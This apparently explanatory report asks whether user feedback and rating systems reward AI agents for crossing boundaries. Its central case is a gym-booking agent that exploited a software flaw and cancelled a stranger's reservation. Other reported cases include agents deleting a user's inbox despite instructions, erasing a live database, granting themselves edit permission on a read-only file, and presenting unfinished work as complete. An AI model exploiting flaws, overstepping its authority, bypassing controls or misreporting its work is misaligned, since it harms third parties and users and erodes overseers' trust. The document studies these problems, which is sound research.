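# Whether user feedback rewards AI agents for crossing boundaries

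## What is boundary-crossing resourcefulness, and who gets to rate it?

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks for someone by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or booking services. Developers shape agents' behaviour partly through feedback, using people's judgements of what a model did to help train the next version. Sometimes an agent finishes its task by crossing a limit it had reason to respect, and often only the person who benefits can rate the result. AI safety researchers have not settled whether this kind of feedback makes agents more likely to cross such limits. A gym booking in Melbourne is a small and fairly complete example of the problem.

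### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported on Andrew Bird, a software developer who found booking a popular gym class a chore and handed the job to OpenClaw. Willison (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging platforms. Bird's agent used Claude Opus 4.6, a model the AI company Anthropic had released in February. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent soon found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes far beyond the permitted window (press accounts give both weeks and months). Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, a stranger, and that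 the cancellation had gone through. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told him. Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not restore the stranger's place.

Bird never asked for a cancellation, but moving one person to the top of a waitlist always moves somebody else down. The agent did something cruder than reordering the list. It removed one person altogether, which moved everyone behind them up by one, including two other strangers who presumably never knew.

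It is unclear how far the story can be trusted. The press accounts are based on the ABC's report, which relies on Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security expert Schneier (2026) shared the story as a real example of a hypothetical he had used in talks. One reader objected that its source had a financial interest in overselling AI.

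The behaviour is reproducible, though. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Aikido, which built a mock gym site with the same two weaknesses and ran the same model through OpenClaw ten times. The agent got past the booking window in nine runs, including five after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another (synthetic) member's reservation, although the researchers never told it to exploit anything. The test is decent evidence that the story could have happened as Bird told it, but weak evidence of how often agents do this, because it covered only ten runs against one mock site with the model's extra reasoning switched off. Aikido's researchers expected more reasoning to produce more refusals. Anthropic had warned in the technical document released with the model that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic" and take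 risky actions without asking first.

Several parties had a stake in that cancellation, but only Bird was in a conversation with the agent. He could complain to it, praise it, press a rating button if the product had one, or just keep using it. The displaced member could do none of this, and would have seen at most a missing reservation, with no sign that an AI was involved. The OECD's incident database entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), mentions the harm to other users who lose fair access, but it does so in an AI-generated summary that no training process has to use. The gym, whose booking rules the agent broke, could complain to its software supplier, which could fix the flaw. Any of them could have written to Anthropic or a newspaper, but that would not have counted as a user rating.

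We also can't conclude that Bird's opinion reached Anthropic, since OpenClaw is separate software running on the user's own machine. The point is who had any way to give feedback, which matters because of what developers do with ratings.

### How feedback becomes training

The standard way to train a model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025) gives a textbook account of it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Usually, a person compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one, often on a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice between the two before training. They can also collect ratings of single responses, either on a scale from one to five or through the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under many chatbots' answers.

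Users also give implicit signals, without meaning to rate anything, when they ask for another attempt, close the tab or type something angry. Lambert treats using these signals more as a possibility than as established practice, because a more specific reward can make training less stable. "User feedback" covers both kinds of signal, as long as they come from users and developers use them to judge or train a model.

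People cannot read every response that a model produces during training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would have preferred. It takes a request and a response and puts out one number. The common version, as Lambert sets it out, rests on a formula from the statistics of contests, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then the predicted chance that a person prefers B is

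P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is one half, and it approaches one as B's lead in score grows. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices that people made. Only the difference between scores is meaningful, so a high score marks a response as better than the alternatives raters saw but does not show that the response is good.

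In an invented example, raters compare two endings to Bird's evening. In A, the agent reports that the class is full and Bird is fourth in line. In B, it reports that Bird is now third because the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation. If seven in ten raters chose B, the best-fitting gap between the two endings' scores would be ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in B's favour. If three in ten chose B, the gap would be the same size in A's favour. The score has no separate entry for the stranger, whose interests affect it only as far as raters gave them weight when choosing.

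The last step is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Lambert stresses how strongly this step optimises for the score. The reward model only approximates what people want, and beyond some point the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. Developers limit this problem by penalising drift away from the model they started with, but they cannot eliminate it. A modest lean among raters may therefore become larger in the trained model.

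Lambert reports that paid professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models. Companies also collect choices from users of everyday products. Some train on those choices, while others use them only to compare versions of a model. Lambert also raises an open question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a request should judge the answers. A requester may reward a model for agreeing with them. If Bird had rated the agent, the requester would also have been the judge, with the further problem that somebody else was paying for the answer.

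### Overeager is not the same as incompetent, hijacked or hostile

Boundary crossing means getting a task done by exceeding what the user authorised or what others' rules and rights allow. An agent is overeager when it goes beyond its mandate to pursue the user's goal rather than its own. "Resourcefulness" is a kinder but also accurate word for much the same trait. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described the gym story alongside a major advance that Claude had just made on a 167-year-old mathematical problem, after 650 failed ideas. Persisting past the first obstacle is most of what people want from an agent, but it becomes a problem when the obstacle is somebody's reservation.

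Agents also do damage for other reasons, and feedback would affect each differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about a safeguard for its coding agent, distinguishes overeagerness from three other causes. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote that it did not then see in practice, although it tests every release for it. According to Anthropic, overeagerness is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving carried one step too far. Incompetence, where the agent cannot do the job, is a separate failure that any user can mark down.

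The gym agent was overeager under this scheme, because it had more than enough skill, no attacker was steering it, and the goal was Bird's. It may also have made an honest mistake, since it presented the cancellation as a test and only afterwards proved unable to reverse it. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), classified the incident as "specification gaming", its term for a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. That term fits a little loosely, because Bird did want to move up the list and the problem was the means the agent used.

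*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the user's request authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads something sensitive. In the paper's recurring example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the two that are obviously rubbish and asks about the rest. An overeager agent also deletes an old backup that happens to hold the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Because it still completed the task, it would pass a test that checks only for completion.

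Under this definition, an action crosses a boundary only if the user didn't authorize it. That seems right for the user's own files, but it is too narrow for the gym case. If Bird had told the agent to remove the stranger from the list, the agent would have been following instructions that Bird had no right to give. Boundary crossing therefore has to include violations of other people's rules and rights, even when the agent does exactly what the user asked.

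### Who pays, and who notices

User feedback on a crossing depends a good deal on whom it harms and whether the user finds out. In one data-migration example from *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark for overeager coding agents, every pairing of agent and model leaked a live system's passwords, though the request gave no reason to do so.

| | The user notices | The user does not notice |
|---|---|---|
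| The user pays | A coding agent erases the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backup, in a case that Qu and colleagues cite | An agent exposes the user's passwords during a data migration and the task still passes as complete, as in *SNARE* |
| Someone else pays | The gym agent cancels a stranger's reservation and tells Bird | Asked to "cancel my job", an agent on a shared computing cluster tries to delete the closest match by name, which could be a colleague's, in an example from Anthropic |

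Feedback should discourage boundary-crossing when it harms users and they notice. People who lose a database complain, rate the product badly or leave. But if a user doesn't notice the harm, the rating reflects a finished task. The effects show up later, and the user may never connect them to that task.

The gym cell is the contested one. Bird knew what had happened and to whom, so any rating he gave would have depended on how he weighed his own place in the queue against a stranger's. In the last cell, even a scrupulous user is no help, because the user sees nothing to object to. Documented cases there are scarce because the person harmed may not know whose agent did it. One possible case appears in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library wrote after rejecting an agent's code. Nobody had identified the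 agent's owner at the time, so nobody could tell whether the owner had noticed.

The agent's own report often determines which of the two columns a case belongs in. Bird learned of the cancellation because the agent's message mentioned it. If the message had given only his new position, the case would have belonged in the last cell, and he would have had less reason to rate the agent lower.

### The hypothesis

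The claim that user feedback rewards agents for crossing boundaries consists of three linked claims, and it would be seriously weakened if any one of them were false.

1. Raters are unrepresentative. The people whose judgements reach developers differ from the people who live with the consequences. They may be enthusiasts, meaning heavy and early-adopting users, where most users are not; Bird, who was testing OpenClaw and works in the industry, is closer to an enthusiast than to the average gym-goer. And they are users, where the affected third parties, the outsiders who bear a consequence of the agent's action, are not. This link fails if the judgements that count come from a wider group, or if the raters judge much as outsiders would.

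2. Raters approve of crossings that serve them. This one fails if people dislike a rule broken on their behalf enough to mark it down. Bird is at best a mixed witness here: he tried to have the cancellation reversed, and later called the episode "a warning signal to use it responsibly".

3. Training or product choice acts on that approval. Training can do so through a reward model. Product choice needs no reward model at all: a company releases whichever version wins more votes, or customers drift towards the agent that gets them into the class. The link fails if developers set such votes aside, or train against overreach hard enough to outweigh them. It also fails as an explanation if agents learned to overreach somewhere else, for instance from automatic checks that reward a finished task and involve no human rater.

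Some links are harder to repair than others. A developer could replace the enthusiasts with a perfectly representative sample of users and still not have asked the person who was first on the waitlist. A weaker version of the second claim is also enough for the argument. Users who never see the crossing don't have to approve of it, as long as they like the result.

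## Who supplies the feedback that shapes AI agents?

Developers can judge how well a model did by asking paid annotators, counting votes on public comparison sites, reading customers' ratings, or inferring satisfaction from what customers do next. These groups differ in size, background and how much of an agent's work they see. For boundary crossing, it matters most whether the rater gains from the result. In the Melbourne gym case, Andrew Bird had just moved up one place on the waitlist, a benefit that a paid annotator reading the transcript would not have shared.

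### Paid annotators

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write that the people who supply ratings for training are often an unrepresentative group of crowdworkers, tech workers and university students, largely from rich Western countries.

Paid annotators usually judge an action without gaining or losing by it. Developers also tell them what to look for. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, then merged their answers into a single reward signal. Instructions like these could lead an annotator to mark down the cancellation of a reservation even though it pleased the user, while instructions that stress finishing the task could have the opposite effect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say model providers disclose little about how they run this stage, which makes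 it hard for outsiders to tell which kind of instruction is more common.

Academic work gives a much clearer view of one group of paid raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They were born in 75 countries and included census-matched samples from Britain and the United States. Only 7% reported using language models every day, and 10% were not familiar with them. But everyone spoke English, and the sample leaned White, Western and educated.

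All 1,500 participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, and 1,396 of them then talked with models about subjects they chose. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which then offered two replies at a time. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings.

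PRISM is good evidence about who the raters were, but it provides little direct evidence about agents because its models could only talk. Raters didn't judge actions such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking, and nobody outside the conversation stood to lose anything.

### What the PRISM participants asked for

One survey question asked participants to write two to five sentences as if instructing a language model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read all 1,500 answers and sorted them by the values expressed. Several of those values are relevant to how an agent should treat limits.

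| Value requested | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Keeping people free from danger or threat | 21% |
| Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty or asking clarifying questions | 18% |
| Customisation to the user or the context | 12% |
| Obedience | 5% |
| Responsibility | 4% |
| Privacy | 2% |

Another 18% objected to AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The requests for prudence and for leaving decisions to people are some evidence that the public doesn't want overeager agents. The low figures don't necessarily mean that people were indifferent. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first, so people may have left out things they took for granted. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two human coders reached an agreement score of 0.49, where zero is chance and one is perfect.

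The most useful finding for agents is that many people wrote conditional rules, distinguishing what an AI should do by default from what it may do on request. One wanted no aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested". Others wrote rules with no exceptions, such as "Never recommend anything that is underhanded, unfair or illegal". The distinctions are sensible, although people probably drew some of them because the survey question invited them to describe how behaviour should change between contexts.

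An agent's default rule might be "don't delete files unless I ask", which the user can lift because the files are theirs. The user has no right to lift a rule against cancelling a stranger's reservation. A rater's vote between two responses doesn't record which kind of rule applies. If the rater prefers the cautious agent, the reward model's training data shows that preference but not whether the bolder action would have been fine with permission or wrong in any case. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single reward signal can represent preferences like these.

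People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what they reward. In a survey, Kirk and colleagues had participants score how important qualities such as factuality were to them, then asked after each conversation why they had chosen the model they liked best. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, though the topics, the models and the design of the task may explain part of the gap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and in two instances the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how someone who sincerely wants the truth can reward a falsehood they didn't notice, and a user can reward an unnoticed boundary crossing in the same way.

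### Voters on comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that began as a university research project in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank models.

LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that ran the site, believed that the site's openness would "attract users that accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users" (users of large language models). *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper in which the site's founders set out the method, says they expected mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" eager to try the latest models. It also says that the study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Both descriptions of the voters were expectations rather than counts, but the second seems more plausible because the site's main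 attraction in those years was comparing new models.

The same paper tested how careful the voters were. Graduate students at Berkeley re-judged a sample of votes blind, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. The votes are therefore decent evidence of which answer is better, but weaker evidence when judging the answers requires looking something up.

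The site has since grown. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of more than three million votes, and by June 2026 the total was more than ten million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Arena's *FAQ* now describes a community that runs "from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers, and everyday users", but gives no proportions. A voting log that the site released in 2024 doesn't show them either, because it identifies each voter only by a scrambled network address.

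Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used those addresses to follow voters over time. They analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within individual voters' records, across 24,508 addresses with votes spanning at least a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

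Voters therefore changed their standard for an acceptable answer, while their ranking of the models stayed stable. Complaints can rise even when a model has not changed, so more complaints about a new model do not necessarily mean it is worse. The makeup of the crowd is only part of the problem, because even a fixed panel of raters would have changed its standard.

### Voters on agents

Comparing agents takes longer than comparing chatbot answers, and agents receive fewer votes. *Computer Agent Arena*, a platform for agents that operate a computer, collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Its users watched agents work in simulated, cloud-hosted environments. This makes comparisons fair and safe, but most of the people an agent could harm are absent from the simulation. For example, an agent that cancels a booking there has probably not taken away a real person's reservation.

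*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that analyse data. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. Each user supplied a task and a dataset, and two anonymous models each produced a complete analysis with a report, code and files. After voting, users could pick reasons from a list: more accurate, more complete, better report, better charts, better code, faster, or other. They most often chose "more complete". Reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, and so were analyses that had taken longer, even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for which models were competing.

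The list has no option for an agent that kept to its instructions or left something alone. A user who cared about that could write it under "other", but most people pick from what a form offers. Sun and colleagues also gave 500 of the comparisons to three AI judges. People chose the analysis with more charts 13% more often than the judges did on average, while the judges put more weight on validation and consistent numbers. The result suggests that users reward work they can see, and agents often cross boundaries in the parts users don't look at.

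OpenBlock, a company that runs its own arena where users vote on agents, has described partnerships to reach non-technical users, presumably because it had too few of them.

### Buttons and logged behaviour

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use paired votes. People bring their own tasks to its Agent Mode, and Arena turns their reactions into scores. The published method shows how both a rating button and ordinary conversation can become feedback.

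At launch, Arena combined five signals. Three came from users:

- Users can press approve or disapprove after every turn, and the last press decides whether the task counts as a success.
- Arena looks for praise ("looks great") and complaints ("this is broken") in users' messages, and counts the task as a success if praise outnumbers complaints.
- When a user corrects the agent, Arena records whether the user accepts the fix.

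The other two signals came from the agent's technical record. They measured how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist. Arena updated the signals on 18 November.

To compare models, Arena assigns one at random to each session. If Y is the outcome of a session on one signal, such as 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, then the score of model k is

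score(k) = E[Y | model k] − E[Y | baseline]

where E means the expected value and the baseline is typically an even mix of all the models. In an invented example, if users approved 70% of one model's tasks and the even mix earned 60%, the model would score plus ten points. Arena calculates a score for each signal and then averages them.

Random assignment keeps enthusiasts from inflating a favourite model's score by choosing it, but it doesn't change who visits the site. A model can win a fair experiment among people who like bold agents and still annoy everyone else.

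Bird's case shows what a system like Arena would record, although he did not use it. If he had pressed approve, the task would have counted as a success. But his request to undo the cancellation looks like a failed correction, which would have counted against the agent. None of the five signals measures the stranger's loss, so it could have lowered the score only because Bird learned of it and cared enough to object.

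Arena uses these signals to rank models rather than to train them. Arena's *Privacy Policy* also covers data on whether a user highlighted or copied a response. Design Arena, a separate site that compares AI-made designs, uses a language model to score how satisfied the user sounds in every follow-up request, so typing "looks great" is in effect a vote, though the user may not know it.

Such feedback greatly widens the pool of raters, because it includes people who would never press a button, but it doesn't give them a better view of what the agent did. Agent Mode sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. Few people will read all of that before approving. Arena also describes a rare failure it calls "bluffing", in which an agent presents a partly finished job as complete, so the user's approval reflects the agent's account of the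 work more than the work itself.

### How typical are the people who use agents?

Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reported that ChatGPT had nearly 800 million weekly users by August 2025, and that about 35% of the registered voters it polled had used ChatGPT in the past week. The almost two thirds who hadn't can still be affected by other people's agents, for example when an agent tries to move its user up a waitlist they are also on.

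Handing whole jobs to an agent is a more specialised activity, but it extends well beyond programming. Arena counted 160,480 Agent Mode tasks in one week around the June launch. Writing code made up 17.5% of them and debugging 8.9%, so just over a quarter were software work. Research, planning, image and video work, and documents each accounted for around a tenth.

The mix of tasks changes as sessions grow longer. Among more than 3,400 sessions with very long chains of tool use, 53.2% were coding or debugging. These long sessions probably matter most for overreach, since an agent that takes more steps has more chances to exceed its instructions. Programmers may also judge them differently than other people do. They are better placed to spot a reckless command, which could make them stricter, but they can often restore a deleted file from an earlier version, which could make them more relaxed.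 Usage figures alone can't show which effect is stronger.

Most opening messages from Arena's users handed the agent a whole job, often asking it to work autonomously. After the first response, users took back control far more often than they gave the agent more. Even people keen enough to use an agent arena seem to want some limits, at least once they have seen what the agent does.

### What happens to the votes

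Ratings can shape agents only if they reach the companies that build the agents. Arena's terms allow it to include conversations in public research datasets and in private evaluations with model providers, after removing details that identify the user. Arena also tells visitors in *How It Works* that it passes some feedback to developers "to help them build better models for people like you". Arena's visitors may be unusual, so the concern is that their feedback will lead developers to build models that suit them rather than users in general.

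Votes can also influence which models reach the public. Developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena tells users that their feedback can directly affect "which models move forward". Arena also sells analyses drawn from its users to model labs and other companies. Constantin reported that this evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months.

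Arena has used its votes directly to train at least one model. In October 2026 it described training the image generator FLUX.2-dev on five million of its paired votes, together with scores against written criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's own image leaderboard, so votes from a public site can move a model towards what its voters like. But generating a picture gives a model no chance to cross a boundary such as jumping a waitlist, and the result doesn't show that any developer has trained an agent in this way.

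### Who is missing

Arena's June figures cover tasks, sessions and tool calls, but not how many people produced them or pressed either button. The totals would look the same if a small group of heavy users supplied most of the ratings. Reweighting can give more weight to a rare kind of rater, but only if someone knows who the raters are. The paid workforces supply most of the data, yet outsiders can find out even less about them.

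Some groups are missing from the feedback for ordinary reasons, and a developer with enough money could find and ask all of them. PRISM left out people who don't speak English and had little coverage of poorer countries. People who don't use AI give no ratings, and those who tried an agent and gave up stop providing data when their opinions would be most informative.

Affected third parties are harder to include. A researcher can recruit people who resemble the stranger on Bird's waitlist, but the stranger has no obvious way to complain to the developer. Businesses face a similar difficulty when agents enter their systems. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of 30 agents, found that website operators cannot verify or control agents' access. Only one of the agents, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests so that a site could confirm where they came from.

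Someone other than the user can still inspect an agent's record. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. It reported failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming checks that the agent never performed. The index does much more than count approvals, but it measures how well models follow human intent, which in a session with one user will usually mean that user's intent. Later that month Arena let Agent Mode connect to Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar, where much of what an agent can change also belongs to or affects other people.

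## Which oversteps do users punish, and which do they accept?

Users object most when an agent gets around a security control, exposes private information, or does something that affects other people and can't be undone. They are much more tolerant of small extras that look helpful, and often agree to them when the agent asks first. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments that showed people the overstep. In ordinary use, people approve nearly every action an agent proposes, and it is hard to know how often they have thought about it before approving.

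### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, whether or not the task succeeded. From these cases they built MANDATE, a list of 23 types of failure in seven groups.

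A language model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Two of the researchers checked its labels against their own for 95 posts. The failures it reported were nearly always correct (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of those the researchers found (recall 0.66). The table shows nine of the 23 types of failure.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
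|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed procedure | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
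| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Complaints that an agent asked too little outnumbered complaints that it asked too much by 276 to 81. The types of failure in which an agent clearly exceeded its authority, including two small ones not in the table, make up 14.4% of all failures. That probably understates how many complaints involve an overstep, because if a user tells an agent to ask before editing and it edits anyway, MANDATE classes this as ignoring an instruction.

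One of the best-known cases of an agent harming its own user probably falls under that heading too. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yue counts as an enthusiast, since she works in the field and gave an agent access to her own email. Her expertise didn't protect her, and no technical control enforced her instruction. She was also unusually well placed to be heard, and Fast Company covered the story, whereas most people who lose their email to an agent could only file a complaint.

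The Reddit counts cover only oversteps that users disliked, because Mittal and colleagues left out success stories and counted only behaviour that went against the user's expectations. If an agent broke a gym's booking rules and its user was delighted, the post would not count as a failure. They chose users as the judges partly because users bear the consequences of what an agent does. Yue did bear them, but in the Melbourne gym case a stranger lost a reservation.

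### Serious failures are the hard ones to see

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who use agents often. Each person read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failures. For each failure, they said whether they had experienced it, then rated from one to five how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent again.

Bypassing a security control was rated the most serious failure, with an average of 4.24, followed by exposing private information at 4.14. In one bypass scenario, an agent agreed to leave a read-only company file alone and then gave itself permission to edit it. Asking too often averaged 1.93. Willingness to delegate again was also unusually low after a bypass, averaging 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than after the other failures.

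Users want to punish at least one kind of boundary crossing, but they don't expect to notice it. Across the 23 types of failure, people generally expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Bypassing controls, acting without asking and handing work to other agents without permission were among those rated both serious and hard to notice. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated bypassing controls had experienced it, while 15 of 17 had met an agent that agreed with them against the evidence. Bypassing may be less common, but these figures also leave out any cases that people didn't notice.

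People were also poor at remembering failures. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked each survey participant to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific account of a delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. Of the 16 participants who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the survey recalled it unprompted. How many people had experienced a failure was essentially uncorrelated with how often participants recalled it (−0.06) and with how often it appeared in the Reddit counts (0.03). The percentages in the table therefore indicate what people post about, and a developer who relied on complaints to estimate how often its agents overstep could be badly misled.

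People who had experienced a failure were more forgiving. They rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to research on risky choices, which found that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

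Recruitment may also explain part of the difference. The survey included only frequent users, so it probably missed people who gave up on agents after a disaster. Developers' ratings also miss these people.

Users can also give a low severity rating to an overstep that caused them a lot of trouble. One participant reported discarding all of an agent's changes after it overstepped and redoing the repair by hand. They now spell out the limits of each task and inspect every change before saving it, yet they rated the failure "slightly serious" and said they were "somewhat likely" to delegate again. Participants who had experienced oversteps often restricted the agent's permissions in response. That is a kind of punishment, but it registers as negative feedback only if the developer counts changes to settings.

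### Regretting a task that succeeded

People can be unhappy with an action even when they asked for it and it went well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent, using synthetic documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from one to five on several questions.

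| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation.

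Sending the email was only loosely an overstep, because the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged having "prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written" but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. The agent followed the request but skipped a check that the students had taken for granted. An evaluation that compares an agent's actions with the user's literal words would not detect a problem.

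Trust dropped in the email task even though checking the assignment had the highest stakes, so the importance of the task doesn't explain the reaction. When checking the assignment, the agent only made a recommendation, which the student could verify before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues think trust dropped because the email both went to another person and could not be recalled, although they note that the two tasks differed in other ways. A milder version of the complaint came up in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a harmless file to their folder without mentioning it.

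What a developer learns about this regret depends on what the developer asks. Nearly all the students would have complained if asked about permission, but if asked about success, they would have given an average score of 3.70 out of five, which looks decent. That was the lowest success score of the five tasks, so the students' irritation may have affected it, or the emails may have been weaker than the other work. With a single approve button, each user decides which question to answer.

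Despite their regret, none of the 20 students ruled out using the agent, though 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. They strongly agreed that they would use it in future with the right safeguards.

### What people allow when the agent asks

Unlike the students, who could not stop the email, people in Yan's experiment had a chance to stop the assistant's actions. In August 2026, 113 American adults who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

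Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Thirty-four people approved or denied every action. For another 44, a model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven extras, to the participant. The remaining 35 set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

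The experiment measures which extra actions people will accept when an assistant describes them plainly and asks. Once a user has approved such an action, it is no longer unauthorised. The table shows how often participants said yes.

| Extra action | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
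| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Nearly everyone accepted the phone call, which cost nothing and helped with the trip. The public post was the least popular action in every group. The call also reached someone outside the conversation, so people don't seem to object to outside contact itself. They probably weighed each action's possible downsides against how much it helped.

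The participants who reviewed every action clearly distinguished necessary actions from extra ones, allowing 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the extras. Still, 40% is a lot for actions nobody had asked for, which included a permanent deletion and a look through private messages.

The people who set their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 extras that the assistant asked about. The table's last column overstates the contrast because it leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked. Of all the extras, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among the people who had to approve each action. Yan added more participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar without them. The experiment can't show why the gap exists,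 but writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

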